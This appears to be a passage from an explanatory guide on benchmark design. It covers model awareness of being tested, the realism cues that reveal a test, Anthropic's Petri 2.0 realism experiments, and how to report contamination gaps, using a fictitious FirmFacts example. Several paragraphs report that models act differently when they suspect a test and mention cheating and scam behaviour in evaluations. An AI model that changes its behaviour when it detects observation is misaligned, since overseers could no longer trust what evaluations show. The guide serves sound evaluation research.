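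Without prompting, models less often mention that they might be being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of answers under every condition. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. Suspecting a test can affect behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models outright that a prompt was a test of their behaviour reduced the measured bias in almost all of them.

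Names may be one clue that a test is artificial. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which studied whether models would run a marketplace scam, one model took "example.com" in the user's details as a sign of a simulation. The scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives low marks for realism to a chief executive called John Smith and a phone number made of fives. Those marks reflect its writers' judgement, not a measurement of what models notice.

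Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested edits that made scenarios more realistic in a tool that uses one model to check another's behaviour. The edits added specific, varied names and places, made the background more concrete and removed obvious invitations to misbehave. For Claude models, they reduced stated awareness of the test by a median of 21.7%. Adding a program that requested rewrites of implausible messages brought the reduction to 47.3%. The experiment did not measure the effect of the names separately from that of the other edits.

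Making a test more realistic does not always change the result. In another experiment with the same tool, Anthropic used instructions, tools and code from real deployments. This raised the share of comparisons in which the test looked more realistic from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' cheating rate did not change significantly.

Most of this research concerns behaviour such as honesty, which might change if a model detects that it is being observed. Recognising a test probably matters less for school maths problems, which look like tests with or without invented names. Recognition could still distort a familiarity gap if the changed version looks more artificial than the original. An author can check by asking a model which of the two versions seems more like a test. If it usually picks the changed one, less conspicuous names may help.

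Some clues that a task is a test are unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a task may be so unlike a model's current work that the model would reasonably suspect a test, however natural the details.

### Is familiarity cheating?

On one view, any help from familiar content is an unfair shortcut. If a test is meant to measure reading, a model shouldn't get credit for already knowing what the document says, because its score would overstate how well it can read a contract between two small companies that nobody has written about.

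The opposing view is that background knowledge is part of being good at a job. A pharmacist who reads "paracetamol, 10 grams, four times a day" knows at once that the dose is dangerous. If a benchmark replaces paracetamol with an invented drug, neither the pharmacist nor the model can spot the mistake. The lower score would then leave out an ability that matters to patients.

The intended use determines which view applies, as with SynthWorlds's navigation task. But neither view justifies giving credit for a memorised test answer, because it helps only when someone asks the same question again.

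An organisation whose work includes both kinds of material can combine the scores:

Expected score = w × familiar score + (1 − w) × unfamiliar score

If a share w of an organisation's work involves familiar material, a model's expected score on that work is w × the familiar score + (1 − w) × the unfamiliar score. For example, if a model scores 86% on familiar documents and 80% on unfamiliar ones, and 30% of the organisation's documents are familiar, its expected score is 0.3 × 86 + 0.7 × 80 = 81.8%. The familiar score should come from new questions about well-known subjects, because memorised answers may have raised the score on an old benchmark.

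### What to report

A reader can judge a changed benchmark only if its authors report more than one score. Suppose a benchmark called FirmFacts contains 120 published company reports with five questions each. Its generator creates four fictitious versions of each report, with new names and figures. The table shows what its authors should publish about Model A.

| Item | FirmFacts example |
|---|---|
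| Original and changed scores | 88.0% of 600 original questions; 81.0% of 2,400 changed questions |
| Gap and uncertainty | 7.0 points; 95% interval 4.1 to 9.9, paired and grouped by report |
| Number of variants | Four per report; scores on the four sets ranged from 79.8% to 82.2% |
| Generator version | Version 1.3, with the code and name lists archived |
| Seed policy | Seed fixed before any model was run; a new secret seed for each release; old seeds published |
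| Human control | 300 people assigned at random; 84% on originals and 82% on changed versions; interval for the gap −2.5 to 6.5 |
| Clean-model control | 62.0% on originals and 59.5% on changed versions; interval for the gap −0.7 to 5.7; fidelity 0.90 |
| Claim | Accuracy on short reports about unfamiliar companies |

The interval for Model A's gap is based on a separate gap for each of the 120 reports. If those gaps have a standard deviation of 16 points, the standard error is 16/√120, or about 1.5 points. The 3,000 answers can't be counted as independent because each report supplies 25 of them.

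The clean model lost 2.5 points, so some of Model A's 7-point gap may come from harder questions. Subtracting that loss leaves 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 8.8 if the two estimates are independent. Familiarity probably helped Model A, but the amount is very uncertain. The clean model is also much less accurate than Model A, so the added difficulty may have affected Model A by a different amount.

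The authors can claim that Model A answers about 81% of such questions correctly when the companies are unfamiliar. But they can't attribute the 7-point gap from its original score to contamination alone, because knowledge of the real companies would have helped too. They could separate the two effects by writing new questions about the same real reports, matched in difficulty to the old ones. Memorised answers to the old questions would be an unlikely explanation for the gap if Model A also scored about 88% on the new ones, but a likely explanation if it scored closer to 81%.
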